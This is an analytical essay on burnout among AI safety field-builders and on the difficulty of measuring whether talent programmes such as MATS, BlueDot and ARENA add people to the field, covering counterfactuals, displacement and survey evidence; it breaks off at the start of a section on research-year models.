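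Students often do this work with no pay and no manager. *Things EA Group Organisers Need To Hear* describes the experience of a former organiser of the effective altruism group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. After one semester as an organiser, they became in effect co-president of that group and president of a new animal advocacy group, while taking five classes. Other leaders had graduated or taken time off for their mental health, so the organiser had to work out most of the new duties alone. Attendance fell until they sometimes sat alone in the office, hoping someone would come. Meanwhile the university's AI safety group was growing quickly, and the organiser concluded that they themselves were the common factor in all the failures.

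By late spring they were sometimes lying on the floor of their apartment and finding it hard to get up. They also noticed they were sullen with the people they worked with. They resigned from every position and handed their duties to people they had trained, and the groups got through the rest of the semester more or less unharmed. In Demerouti and Bakker's model, this was a job with heavy demands and few resources.

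The organiser says that at least two or three other student leaders also had seriously bad experiences. An organiser at the University of Arizona replied that their group probably had the same underlying problems but had not yet seen significant burnout.

Having a manager doesn't necessarily solve the problem. One member of the 2026 Generator Residency, a summer programme for generalists at Constellation, said several residents were surprised by basic difficulties in working with more senior people: expectations were unclear, and tasks that weren't urgent got dropped. The resident suspects that a field with such high stakes rewards people more for responding well to emergencies than for ordinary reliability.

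Students and paid staff face different kinds of insecurity. The Generator resident knows students who have treated running an AI safety group as a full-time job while doing the minimum needed to stay enrolled. They risk finishing with poor grades and no job. The Wisconsin organiser thought organising had done little for their own career, apart from showing other effective altruists that they were committed. Paid organisers on one-year grants may have to apply for the next grant before anyone can tell whether the last one achieved anything.

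### What the stakes add

Many jobs involve long hours, poor management and dealing with upset people. Field-builders in AI safety may also believe that their work could affect whether humanity survives.

This belief makes it hard to justify rest. In the survey that Spencer Greenberg's team ran for 80,000 Hours, one respondent wrote that the world's need is effectively unlimited, so "'I did enough today' almost never arrives". An organiser who thinks that one more conversation might bring in an important researcher has no clear stopping point like the one a teacher reaches after marking a pile of essays.

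The work can also keep people in a state of alarm. Therapists who mostly treat people working on existential risks told Luisa Rodriguez about a chronic, low-grade emergency state, in which people compulsively check the news and feel they can't slow down. Some go through cycles of working frantically, neglecting their own needs and then crashing.

People may not get used to frightening news, even though exposure to a feared thing usually reduces the fear. Greenberg explains why with the example of a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. The friend checks the weather constantly and flies only when it looks good. The friend therefore learns that flying is safe if you check the weather constantly, and the fear remains. Rodriguez pointed out that flying really is safe and AI may not be. Even so, reading every story about a new model doesn't make anyone safer.

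The desire for status may wear people down as much as the stakes do. Greenberg thinks people can come to compete over who works hardest because they expect to be admired for it. Rodriguez recognised some of this. Rodriguez had believed the hard work was purely for impact, but on reflection also wanted to be admired and to be a good student in a manager's eyes. Someone at a law firm could have the same motives, so part of what looks like the burden of saving the world may be ordinary competition.

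Living and working with the same people can make all of this harder to escape. The Generator resident describes leaving a desk at Constellation to talk about AI safety over lunch, going home to housemates who work on AI, and then going out to an event with more of the same talk. Another resident arrived well connected and fairly sure of making a major life change to join the field, but burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career. Workload alone didn't seem to explain this, as the resident already had trouble separating work from the rest of life. In the same account, a senior programme manager suggested that burnout in AI safety can be high even where hours are not especially long, because people find it hard to stop thinking about work with such moral weight.

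This seems plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Therapists see people who have sought therapy, and Greenberg's survey had no comparison group doing similar work with lower stakes. The Generator resident also acknowledges that Constellation is intense and other high-pressure fields may produce many of the same patterns.

### Activist burnout

Activists are probably the group most like AI safety field-builders that researchers have studied closely. Paul Gorski, Cher Chen and others interviewed 22 activists in social justice and human rights, 14 in social justice education and 17 in animal rights. Faunalytics' *Emotional Labor, Burnout, And Animal Advocacy* reports that activists across this research described worsening physical and emotional health and a loss of hope.

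These researchers define burnout more narrowly than Maslach does. Driscoll (2020) explains that an activist who stops for any reason has dropped out, while one who burns out has had to cut back or leave because of accumulated stress. An exhausted organiser who carries on as before would not count as burned out.

The education activists felt guilty about taking time for themselves, and even about discussing burnout. The Society Pages attributes this to their movement's culture of martyrdom. Gorski, quoted in Reed College's *Avoiding Burnout on the Picket Line* (2016), says that social justice movements often treat self-care as self-indulgence. People in AI safety say very similar things about rest, but the education activists weren't trying to prevent human extinction. So believing that a cause matters more than you do is enough to make you feel guilty about a weekend off, even if you don't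 think the world may end.

Another similarity is the gap between how urgent the problem feels and how slowly anything changes, which Gorski told VICE can cause burnout in activists. Field-builders have good reason to recognise this gap, since many think AI may become dangerous soon, and a student they meet today may take years to become useful.

The animal rights study also found a good deal of strain within the movement. Its 17 participants included paid staff and volunteers; 13 were women and five were people of colour. Faunalytics' *No One's Paying Me To Cry* reports that marginalised activists suffered most from this kind of strain, because they often met discrimination in advocacy circles. Organisations with similar goals also fought over whether to be radical or gradual. In the education study, activists of colour said that racism in their own movement had sped up their burnout. Teaching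 these activists to rest without guilt would not have changed how their colleagues treated them.

All three studies are small and rely on people's accounts of their own burnout, without comparing them with similar activists who had stayed well. They can suggest causes to test among field-builders, but they can't show which matters most. One important difference between the groups is that activists often have opponents who target them, while field-builders mostly deal with people who have chosen to come.

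### Overwork, hopelessness, identity or insecurity

People in and around AI safety have offered at least four explanations for burnout. They can all apply to the same person, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overwork | People with the longest hours are the most exhausted, and recover when their hours fall | People with moderate hours burn out just as often |
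| Hopelessness | People burn out when they stop believing that the work will help | Burned-out people are mostly still hopeful |
| Over-identification with the mission | People stay in jobs that harm them because leaving feels like a betrayal | People with a full life outside work burn out just as often |
| Ordinary job insecurity | Strain rises as a grant runs out and falls with a permanent contract | Permanent staff do no better than those on short grants |

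Overwork is the cause with the best evidence from other occupations, since workload had the highest correlation in the table of working conditions. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* rejects it as the usual cause in this field, because its author knows many people who took weeks or months off and came back to the same problem. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone whose problem was overwork would also still have it if they returned from a month's holiday to the same 70-hour week. A better test would be to cut people's hours permanently and see whether they improved.

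The same post argues that the usual cause is hopelessness, because it is miserable to work on something you expect to fail when you also expect the failure to kill you. It suggests two ways for people to check this for themselves. If they feel hopeless about most things, not only AI, the hopelessness is probably a symptom of depression. If they thought for years that the field was unlikely to succeed and felt fine, something else is probably wrong.

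Greenberg's survey gives some reason to doubt that hopelessness is the main cause of burnout. In it, 59 per cent of respondents chose burnout and 29 per cent chose hopelessness or depression. Even if everyone in the second group also chose burnout, about half of those who chose burnout would not have reported hopelessness, and the true share is probably larger. This isn't decisive, because the survey covered more than AI safety, and a person can doubt that their work will succeed without describing themselves as hopeless.

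Over-identifying with an organisation mainly explains why people don't leave, according to a personal account by someone who burned out badly at an effective altruism organisation. Most people who dislike a job try to improve it and then quit. This person stayed because they identified too closely with the organisation, whose members were the first people who had really believed in them. They spent about two years trying to fix things, while the job got slightly better and then slightly worse. One day they came into the office, tried to start work and couldn't.

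Gorski qualifies this explanation in Refinery29 (2022), saying that all activists put their cause above their own needs to some degree, and that the trouble starts when they let it damage their health. Devotion alone would therefore be a poor warning sign. A better one might be whether someone can seriously imagine resigning. The statistical evidence is also modest, as the review of 65 studies found a weak link between exhaustion and performance-based self-esteem and rated the evidence for it as low or very low.

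Job insecurity had the weakest correlation of the four, at 0.16, but this may understate its effect. The review counted security as part of reward, along with esteem and promotion, and the correlation for lack of reward, 0.35, may include some of the effect of insecurity. The workers in those studies were also mostly in established occupations such as nursing and teaching, while many field-builders may have much shorter contracts.

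The most informative evidence would come from following field-builders through changes that affect one possible cause of burnout at a time. For example, some will have a grant renewed for three years while their hours and opinions about AI stay the same. If they feel much better within a few months, insecure funding was a large part of the problem. Comparing AI safety career advisers with university careers staff who have similar hours and contracts would also help. A large difference in burnout would suggest that something about the field itself was responsible, though that could include housing and friendships as well as the stakes.

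Until someone collects that evidence, the most reasonable guess is that overwork and lack of support cause much of the initial burnout, and that over-identification keeps people in the job long after they should have changed it. Hopelessness probably explains some cases very well, but many others not at all.

### What protects people

Demanding work doesn't always wear people out. The person who burned out after two years of trying to fix a job thinks some people can work 70 hours a week without harm if they get enough from the work, such as meaning, autonomy or a sense of accomplishment, while others can slowly burn out on 35. This fits the claim that resources reduce the strain of demanding work, but it is one person's opinion, and 70 hours would be a bad target for most people.

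AI safety supplies meaning more readily than any other resource. When Rodriguez first became convinced that existential risks were real, Rodriguez was excited to have a chance to work on something important that few others took seriously. Therapists told Rodriguez that this reaction is common. Greenberg adds that a shared purpose can make people feel connected to a community. A couple of respondents to Greenberg's survey also felt relief when they started the work.

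The excitement may not last, as the therapists described chronic stress setting in later for some people. People who find their work deeply important can also feel guiltier when they aren't doing it. A sense of meaning probably protects people best when they can also see that they are making progress.

Friendship depends less on results. The Generator resident found that being around people who care about the same problem can make an unusual career much less lonely. The Wisconsin organiser calls organising one of the best and one of the worst experiences of their life, and made lifelong friends through it. But friendship was also one reason they had taken on so much. Much of the appeal was spending time with the other organisers, and it hadn't occurred to them that they could see their friends without organising anything.

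## Why is it hard to tell whether field-building works?

Field-building can lower the risk from AI only through what other people go on to do. Imagine a student who leaves a weekend retreat more interested in AI safety. The organiser sees only that weekend, but the student then spends a year learning to run experiments on AI models, does a fellowship and gets a research job. An AI company uses their research, and its next model is slightly less likely to cause a catastrophe.

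### From an event to lower risk

| Step | What an organiser can record | What the organiser can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Event to interest | Attendance, feedback forms | Whether the student was already interested, and whether the interest lasts |
| Interest to skill | Courses finished, projects done | Whether they would have learned it elsewhere |
| Skill to job | Job titles | Who would otherwise have got the job |
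| Job to useful work | Papers, citations, policy drafts | Whether the work deals with a problem that matters |
| Useful work to lower risk | Almost nothing | Whether a catastrophe became less likely |

People drop out along the way. If half of those remaining got through each of the first four steps, only about three of every 50 participants would end up doing useful work (50 × 0.5⁴). The organiser would have feedback forms from all 50 but couldn't know which three to follow.

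Even perfect records of what those three did would not show whether their work reduced existential risk. Ryan Kidd, who runs the MATS fellowship, made this point in the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a 2026 audit by Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist. Nobody can directly observe such a reduction in the near term, and Kidd thinks the available substitute measures may be very misleading. People in the field still disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models on people's ratings of their answers, has been good or bad for safety.

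### The estimate as a formula

A programme's effect depends on its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. It also depends on displacement, the loss when someone takes a job from a person who would have done it about as well. A simple estimate is:

Effect = participants × (chance of entering the field with the programme − chance without it) × share not displaced × value per person

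Suppose a fellowship has 50 participants, and 20 per cent of them take AI safety jobs. That makes ten jobs. But 12 per cent, or six people, would have taken such jobs anyway, which leaves four. Half of those four take a job that someone equally good would have filled, so the fellowship has added two people to the field:

50 × (0.20 − 0.12) × 0.5 = 2

These numbers are invented, but a real fellowship would have the same difficulty. Its staff would know that it had 50 participants and that ten got jobs, but they would have to guess the rest, and their guesses would change the result. The fellowship added one person to the field if 16 per cent of participants would have entered it anyway, and four if only 4 per cent would have, but its annual report would show ten jobs either way.

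### What would have happened anyway

Programmes rarely collect information about people who did not take part. Thomas-Walters looked at 17 AI safety talent programmes and found that none had published any comparison group. The programmes that mention a counterfactual ask participants what they would have done otherwise. Participants can only guess, because they never experienced the alternative. Some will overrate a fellowship out of gratitude, while others will forget the conversation that first made them apply.

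Selective programmes are especially easy to overrate because they pick able, motivated people, who are also the most likely to find their own way into the field. Thomas-Walters points out that 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and suggests that MATS may be mistaking good selection for good training. The worry is reasonable, but the 30 per cent figure is only weak evidence for it, since people with no other way into the field might also be willing to do MATS unpaid.

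Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety faster, and doesn't need to be the only reason they enter. The formula misses this benefit because people who would have entered anyway cancel out. In the example, if those six people each start six months sooner, the field gains three years of work. The two people the fellowship added would contribute 20 years if each worked for ten. Speed is the smaller benefit here, but it could be most of the benefit of a fellowship if nearly all its participants would have entered the field anyway.

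A comparison group would help, but most programmes are too small to learn much from one on their own. A study needs about 330 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20 per cent and 12 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The invented fellowship would need seven cohorts of 50, plus a similar number of comparable people who hadn't taken part.

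With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 14 percentage points either way. A fellowship that raised the rate by 8 points could easily appear to have kept people out of the field. One commenter on the audit feared that a small study would lead people to think an effective programme doesn't work. Another correctly answered that failing to detect an effect doesn't show there is none, but funders in a hurry may miss that distinction.

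### Sharing the credit

Several organisations may have helped the same student. This makes attribution difficult, because it is unclear how much of the outcome each one caused. Suppose a student went to a retreat, saw a career adviser and received a fellowship, each from a different organisation, and would have given up if any one of these had been missing. Each organisation can truthfully claim the whole career as its counterfactual impact, so adding up their claims counts one career three times.

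When several organisations each take full credit for the same student's career change, a loss can look like a gain. Suppose three organisations each spent $20,000 on the student, and a funder thinks the career change is worth $40,000. Each can report that it produced twice what it spent, even though together they spent $60,000 to get $40,000 of value.

Claims of counterfactual impact can also add up to less than the total impact. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at about the same time. If either had not invented it, the other still would have, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero. The same could be true of two similar introductory courses if every student who took one would otherwise have taken the other.

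Sempere's solution is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. You imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, work out how much each adds on arrival, and average the results over every possible order. The shares always add up to the total. The three organisations that were all necessary each get credit for a third of a career, and the two interchangeable courses each get half the credit.

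Dividing credit this way is a good way to stop organisations from claiming the same career three times, but it doesn't tell a funder what to cut. Closing one of the two interchangeable courses would lose nothing, even though it has half the credit, while closing both would lose every student who needed one of them. The funder still has to ask what its particular decision would change, including how the other organisations would respond.

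80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives an estimate of BlueDot Impact's effect that depends heavily on one assumption. More than 7,000 people have taken BlueDot's courses, and almost 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety roles. The guide assumes that BlueDot made each person in those roles about 10 per cent more likely to join the field, and so credits its small team with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. Assuming 1 per cent would give about ten careers, and assuming 30 per cent would give about 300.

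The same guide estimates that just over a thousand people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2025. Either a very large part of the field has taken a BlueDot course, or the two figures use different definitions of an AI safety role. If most of the field has taken a course, most of those people have probably also had help from a university group, a fellowship or an adviser.

### Who else would have got the job

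Thomas-Walters argues that a job placement makes the field bigger only if the person would not have got the job anyway and nobody equally good would have filled it. None of the 17 programmes had published anything on the second condition, which is harder to check because it means asking employers about the people they didn't hire.

Sempere describes an extreme case, in which one organisation has one job and seven qualified applicants with nothing else to do. Whoever gets the job has a counterfactual impact of zero, because any of the other six could have done it. Training an eighth applicant would achieve nothing. Under the Shapley value, the organisation that created the job gets seven-eighths of the credit. (Sempere's own figure of 85.7 per cent is the one for six applicants.)

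In practice, applicants usually have other options. If the runner-up takes another AI safety job, the field may still have gained someone. 80,000 Hours also argues that talent is heavy-tailed, meaning that the best people are far more productive than the rest, and that the best candidate for an AI safety job is often much better than the second best. If so, displacement is only partial. If the new hire does work worth 1.0 and the runner-up would have done work worth 0.7, the employer gains 0.3.

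The amount of displacement probably depends on the job. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that organisations couldn't take on many junior researchers because they had too few senior people to supervise them. Extra junior applicants would mostly compete for the same places. But a participant who can supervise others, or who founds an organisation, creates places for other people. An average such as the 50 per cent in the example could be far too low for some fellowships and far too high for others.

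The best evidence of how displacement can undo a programme's results comes from employment policy. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) ran a trial of job-placement help for young, educated job seekers in 235 French labour markets. They randomly set the share of job seekers who would be offered help in each market (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all), then randomly chose who would get the offer. This let them compare people who weren't offered help in markets where many others were with people in markets where nobody was.

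After eight months, job seekers assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job. But part of the gain came at the expense of job seekers who had not been helped, especially where jobs were scarce or where they mainly competed with other educated workers. The programme seems to have had very little net benefit. AI safety jobs are more specialised, so this result may not apply to them, but a field with many educated juniors and few openings has some of the conditions in which displacement was worst.

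The trial also shows why comparing fellows with rejected applicants could overstate a fellowship's effect. Suppose the fellowship helps a fellow get an organisation's only opening, which a rejected applicant would otherwise have filled. The fellows then have one more job and the rejected applicants one fewer, so the gap between the groups widens by two jobs even though the field has not grown.

A programme that adds nobody to the field may still be useful. One commenter on the audit noted that fellowships save employers time and money by helping them identify good candidates. Thomas-Walters agreed that this is a real service and that hiring managers could roughly estimate its value. But a list of placements doesn't show whether a funder has paid for this service or for a bigger field.

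### Waiting for results

There is often a long lag between a programme and its intended outcome. Kidd says that the most important results of MATS, such as new organisations and influential research, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme ends. The lag is longer for programmes that reach people earlier in their careers. A university group may introduce a first-year student to AI safety three years before they can take a full-time job.

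Grants often end sooner than that. If a fifth of the job moves in the example happen within a year, a 12-month grant report will show two of the ten jobs. The fellowship's true effect also happens to be two people, but probably not the same two. Only four of the ten jobs were counterfactual, so on average fewer than one of the two reported jobs would be counterfactual (2 × 0.4 = 0.8). The real figure may well be lower, because the people who find jobs fastest are likely to be those who needed the least help.

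Early results can also overstate a programme's effect. The gains that Crépon and colleagues found at eight months didn't last. A fellow who has a job in AI safety after one year may leave the field after two, and a programme that has stopped checking will still count them as a success.

Waiting longer solves some of this but makes attribution harder, since a student who went to a retreat five years ago has met a lot of other people since. The retreat will probably have changed as well, so a favourable result would apply to a version that no longer exists.

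### When a few people matter most

The formula uses the average value per person, which is unreliable when a few people account for most of the total. Someone who has rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, wrote that a course of 15 is mostly for the best three. They roughly guessed that those three often have more impact than the other 12 combined.

Suppose one participant in 100 is worth 100 ordinary ones, so that the average participant is worth about two ordinary ones. A cohort of 50 has a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of including no such person, in which case its average is one. A cohort that includes one such person averages about three. Someone comparing the two cohorts might conclude that the organisers had tripled their effectiveness, even though the programme was the same and the difference was due to luck.

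It would help to know in advance who the exceptional people are. The ML4Good assessor thinks this is possible to some extent, and couldn't recall anyone from the bottom tenth of the ratings ending up in the top tenth. Thomas-Walters cites less encouraging evidence from a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior AI safety researchers and later re-rated them. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings moved a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.37 on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Both accounts can be right, since ratings may rule out the weakest applicants without identifying the strongest.

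People also disagree about how much the stars should count. Thomas-Walters argues that the most impressive applicants are the most likely to enter AI safety without a fellowship, so a programme may make more difference to people near the cut-off. Fellowships probably do change careers more often near the cut-off, but it is less clear that they do more good there. If a star contributes as much as 100 ordinary people, raising the star's chance of entering the field by one percentage point does as much good as recruiting one ordinary person who would otherwise never have entered.

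### Whether the effect is good or bad

All of this assumes that adding a person to AI safety makes things better. Some recruits may end up making AI more powerful instead, which people in the field call capabilities work. Others may do safety research that mainly makes AI products easier to sell, and so speeds up their development. Such a person could have a negative value in the formula but would still count as a successful placement.

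The dispute is sharpest over the AI companies. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) argued that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were, loosely speaking, products of earlier efforts to get people working on existential risk. The commenter thought that if the companies are counted among the results, those efforts have probably done far more harm than good so far.

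Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly must count the benefits equally broadly. These include a long public record of taking the danger seriously and a community that others now turn to for ideas about what to do. Bergal largely agreed, and guessed that without the movement the world would have faced the same risks with less understanding and not much more time. Habryka still found it plausible that the overall effect had been negative. In Habryka's view, some field-building is predictably very good and some predictably very bad, depending largely on whether it sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI.

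Another commenter defended MATS with a hypothetical example. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, the ratio is ten to one. If a programme then adds 500 people to each group, the ratio falls to seven to one (10,500 to 1,500), even though half of its alumni went into capabilities. According to MATS's own data, its actual split is much better, at about eight safety roles for every capabilities role.

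The argument works if the ratio is what matters. But the same programme also increased the number of capabilities researchers by 5 per cent, which may bring dangerous AI sooner and give safety researchers less time. Whether this is worth it depends on how much one extra capabilities researcher speeds up AI, and nobody has measured that. Bergal expects the effect to be much smaller now than in the past, because so many people and so much money are already going into AI. This seems right for a typical fellow, but less clearly so for an exceptional one.

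Field-builders can also damage the field's reputation and put off people who would have been good at the work. 80,000 Hours notes that the most capable people may be the easiest to discourage, because they have high standards and good alternatives. It thinks people rarely give up on the subject after one bad impression, but admits that those who never get involved are hard to survey. The retreat's records don't include people who read the invitation and were put off by the organisers.

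### Why failure stays hidden

A company whose product doesn't work will usually lose its customers, but a fellowship that does nothing to reduce AI risk may still attract applicants, because they want the stipend and the mentor. Its alumni still get the jobs they would have got anyway. The funder sees a popular programme with grateful participants and renews the grant.

A field-building programme has an impact only if people use it and using it changes something that matters. Applications, attendance and funding show only that people use it. If people use a programme but it changes nothing that matters, there are no complaints, because the people who would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe are mostly not participants and can't tell whether their risk has gone down.

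Organisers can quickly learn from participant surveys that the sessions were too long or the mentors were unhelpful, but they could go on improving a programme in this way for years without finding out whether it should exist. This explains an apparent contradiction in 80,000 Hours' advice, which recommends field-building partly because these surveys give organisers fast, concrete feedback, but also describes the work as something "whose impact you may never fully see".

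The same conditions hide both success and failure, so none of this shows that most programmes are failing. A group that persuaded one important researcher may close before anyone knows. One commenter on the audit argued that the programmes obviously work, or at least don't hurt anyone, so their staff should get on with improving them. But the doubts about capabilities work also cast doubt on the claim that the programmes do no harm. Even a harmless programme with no effect takes up the mentoring time of senior researchers, who are in short supply.

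### When time may be short

Kidd expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, within a few years. If this is right, some results of field-building will come too late to matter. Someone who needs two years to become useful will contribute eight years of work before AGI if it is ten years away, but only one if it is three years away.

One commenter on Bergal's post, who expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028, guessed that half the people starting in AI safety over the next year would never catch up with AI at research. Someone replied that newcomers, including some university students, often do useful work in less than a year, so the worry mainly applies to programmes for school pupils. Another reply was that most of the good done by people in AI safety doesn't come from research. The organisations that MATS interviewed expected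 that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for routine technical work and more people with good judgement about what to work on. Employers could therefore stop wanting a skill that a course teaches well.

Other results will come too late to learn from. Suppose there are three years left and a three-month fellowship starts a new cohort every six months, for six cohorts in total. If it takes 18 months after a cohort finishes to see how it went, the first results arrive in month 21, when four of the six cohorts have already started. With 50 people each, the six cohorts total 300 participants, fewer than the 330 needed to tell 20 per cent from 12 per cent.

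Kidd argued against admitting applicants at random partly because time is short and a weaker cohort would waste the best mentors' time. Thomas-Walters answered that this was a reason to look up what had happened to past applicants instead, which would not weaken any cohort or give mentors fellows they had not chosen.

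## What have evaluations of field-building found?

People who work on AI safety often credit a field-building programme with getting them into the field. It is still uncertain how many would have entered it anyway, because nearly every evaluation either asks participants what helped them or looks up what they did next.

### Asking people what influenced them

Coefficient Giving has run two surveys of this kind. It ran the first between September and November 2020 and invited people whose careers its staff and advisers expected to do an unusual amount of good. Most were involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the very long-term future and includes AI safety. At most 217 people answered any one question.

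Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* divides credit among 34 organisations, writers, groups and discussion platforms. Organisations received 60 to 70 per cent, books and other writing 20 to 30 per cent, and groups and platforms 10 to 20 per cent. On another measure, which also counted individuals, about 30 per cent of the credit went to specific people with whom respondents had direct contact. Some of these people had apparently done as much through advice and introductions as whole organisations. Rose is cautious about this result because it comes from only one measure. If it is right, an evaluation that covers only organised programmes will miss much of what field-builders do.

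University groups received 65 to 75 per cent of the credit given to groups of any kind, and the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40 to 55 per cent. Rose thinks this may mean groups at places such as Princeton and MIT could do much more. It may also mean that Coefficient's advisers knew more people from those four universities and so invited more of them.

In 2023 Coefficient repeated the exercise with 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents listed, unprompted, the four most important influences on their careers. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that Coefficient's capacity-building team was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours, 12 per cent named an effective altruism conference and 11 per cent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about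 advanced AI.

The funder asked about its own grantees and found some of its respondents through organisations that do capacity-building. It also funds so much of this work that a high figure was always likely. If one funder supported every university group, for example, everyone who named a university group would count as a success for that funder.

A larger problem is that both surveys mostly cover people who succeeded. In 2023, 82 people named a university group, but nobody knows how many students lost interest after a few meetings, or stayed away from the field because they disliked the people they met. Rose acknowledges this limitation of the first survey.

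The results are also old. The first survey mainly covered influences from 2015 to 2018, and the second from 2020 to 2022. Only six people in the second named MATS, and five named the online AI safety course that grew into BlueDot Impact, because both were new. So the surveys are decent evidence that university groups and 80,000 Hours mattered to people who now work on catastrophic risks, but very little evidence about two of today's best-funded programmes.

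Results also depend heavily on who answers. In a 2022 survey of its own users, 80,000 Hours found that 61 per cent considered it the most influential resource for their careers, but only 20 per cent of Coefficient's respondents put it among their top four influences. 80,000 Hours doesn't seem to have published newer figures of this kind.

### Following alumni

To find out where fellows go, Chris Clay collected the public profiles of 647 current fellows and alumni of nine fellowships. The results, published in early 2026, showed that 12.4 per cent had done another fellowship beforehand and 11.1 per cent did one afterwards. ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, had the highest share who went on to another fellowship, at 20.2 per cent, compared with 6.9 per cent for MATS. Clay thought this much repetition was not very efficient. But students often do several internships before they settle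 on a job, and a second fellowship may be just as sensible for someone moving from technical research to policy.

Clay made a preliminary estimate that about 80 per cent of alumni still work in AI safety. Clay produced it quickly, with AI tools and without a formal definition of an AI safety job. The dataset covers only a third to a half of alumni, and people who have left the field have less reason to mention a fellowship on their profiles. If it covers 40 per cent of alumni, and only half of the rest work in AI safety, the true share would be 62 per cent (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5).

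Missing alumni matter even more in MATS's 2024 analysis, which is based on replies from 72 people in its first four programmes, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of these, 78 per cent were working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. That includes 29 per cent who were doing independent research, many presumably on grants. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if nobody who didn't reply was working on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. The true figure is probably in the upper half of that range, but the survey can't narrow it down.

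MATS also asked what difference it had made. About 68 per cent of respondents had published alignment research during the programme or since, most often as a post on LessWrong, and 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. Someone almost sure they would have written the paper anyway could honestly choose "possibly", so it would help to know how many chose each answer. MATS considers speed its main contribution, and 10 per cent said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14 per cent by one to six months.

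The clearest success in the analysis is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, one of its founders, has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS. He has also credited an early personal grant, encouragement from people in the Bay Area and Apollo's first donors. The organisers of AI Safety Camp, another training programme, list two Apollo founders among their alumni. Each of these contributions may have been necessary, so Apollo's success should not be credited to MATS alone.

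A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. The only available analysis is on an unsigned website, generated in May 2026, that apparently uses internal MATS data. This analysis is hard to trust. Its summary gives the share of respondents at AI safety organisations as 50 to 80 per cent or more, while its table gives at least 83 per cent for every cohort. The summary also ranks professional connections and a stronger CV above new skills, although more respondents chose skills than either of those. In one cohort, 94 per cent supposedly work at AI safety organisations and 100 per cent at leading AI companies. These categories may overlap, but the analysis does not define them, so the figures are of very little use.

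ARENA, a five-week course in London that teaches technical skills for AI safety, surveys participants at the start and end. It received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 course, and 26 people completed it. ARENA reports that participants' average rating of their own skill rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of ten in evaluating language models, and from 3.0 to 6.0 in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results. Participants guessed that learning all the material alone would have taken them about 9.6 weeks.

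ARENA asked participants whether their first ratings had been accurate. Most thought so, but a sizeable minority said they had underestimated themselves, which would exaggerate their progress. The ratings are still fairly good evidence that participants learned something, since few people can build a working reinforcement learning system without the relevant skills, but they don't show whether anyone's career changed.

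Six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety or alignment lined up by the end of the course, but ARENA reports that all six had received their offers before it began. Two more were in hiring processes as a direct result of attending. At the end of the previous course, four people were in hiring processes, one of them as a direct result of the course. These numbers probably understate the course's effect, because a survey on the last day is too early to capture most new jobs.

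BlueDot's most useful evaluation covers its 2022 course on AI alignment. It accepted 342 of 450 applicants and judged that 18 of them were already working on AI safety. Two years later, using a survey and what they had posted online, it identified 123 who were doing so roughly full time. So 105 people had moved into the field, but BlueDot did not claim to have caused all of those moves. It said 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety when they applied, and credited the course with helping them do it sooner or better. The other 20 had planned something else or had no plans, and BlueDot thought most of them would not otherwise have entered the field.

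BlueDot therefore estimates that it added at most 20 of 342 people to AI safety, about 6 per cent, even though 36 per cent ended up in the field. At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. That would be very cheap, but it leaves out whatever other organisations later spent on the same people. BlueDot could also have checked how many of the 108 applicants it rejected entered AI safety. If many did, the estimate would look too high.

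BlueDot Impact's recent publicity is less informative. The organisation advertises that 25 per cent of graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but doesn't define an impactful role or explain how it calculated the figure. BlueDot has now trained over 10,000 people, and 25 per cent of them would be more than 2,500, whereas 80,000 Hours counted nearly 1,000 full-time AI safety roles among more than 7,000 participants, or about 14 per cent. BlueDot may be counting jobs outside AI safety, or basing its percentage on only some of its graduates.

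In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters found that only two of 17 programmes published the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. None had decided before a cohort began what would count as success. LASR Labs, a research programme, reported that 90 per cent of its alumni went on to AI safety or security, but gave this figure only in recruitment posts. Programmes that published full reports, such as MATS and ARENA, had more modest results. It is unclear from this whether the programmes with the highest figures are better or just less careful.

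### Counting research years

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does both research and field-building, published models intended to compare very different programmes in one unit, the quality-adjusted research year (QARY). One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a machine learning research scientist of average ability at the peak of their career. The work must be as relevant to safety as research on adversarial robustness, which means making AI models resist inputs designed to fool them.

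The Center adds up each participant's work over 60 years:

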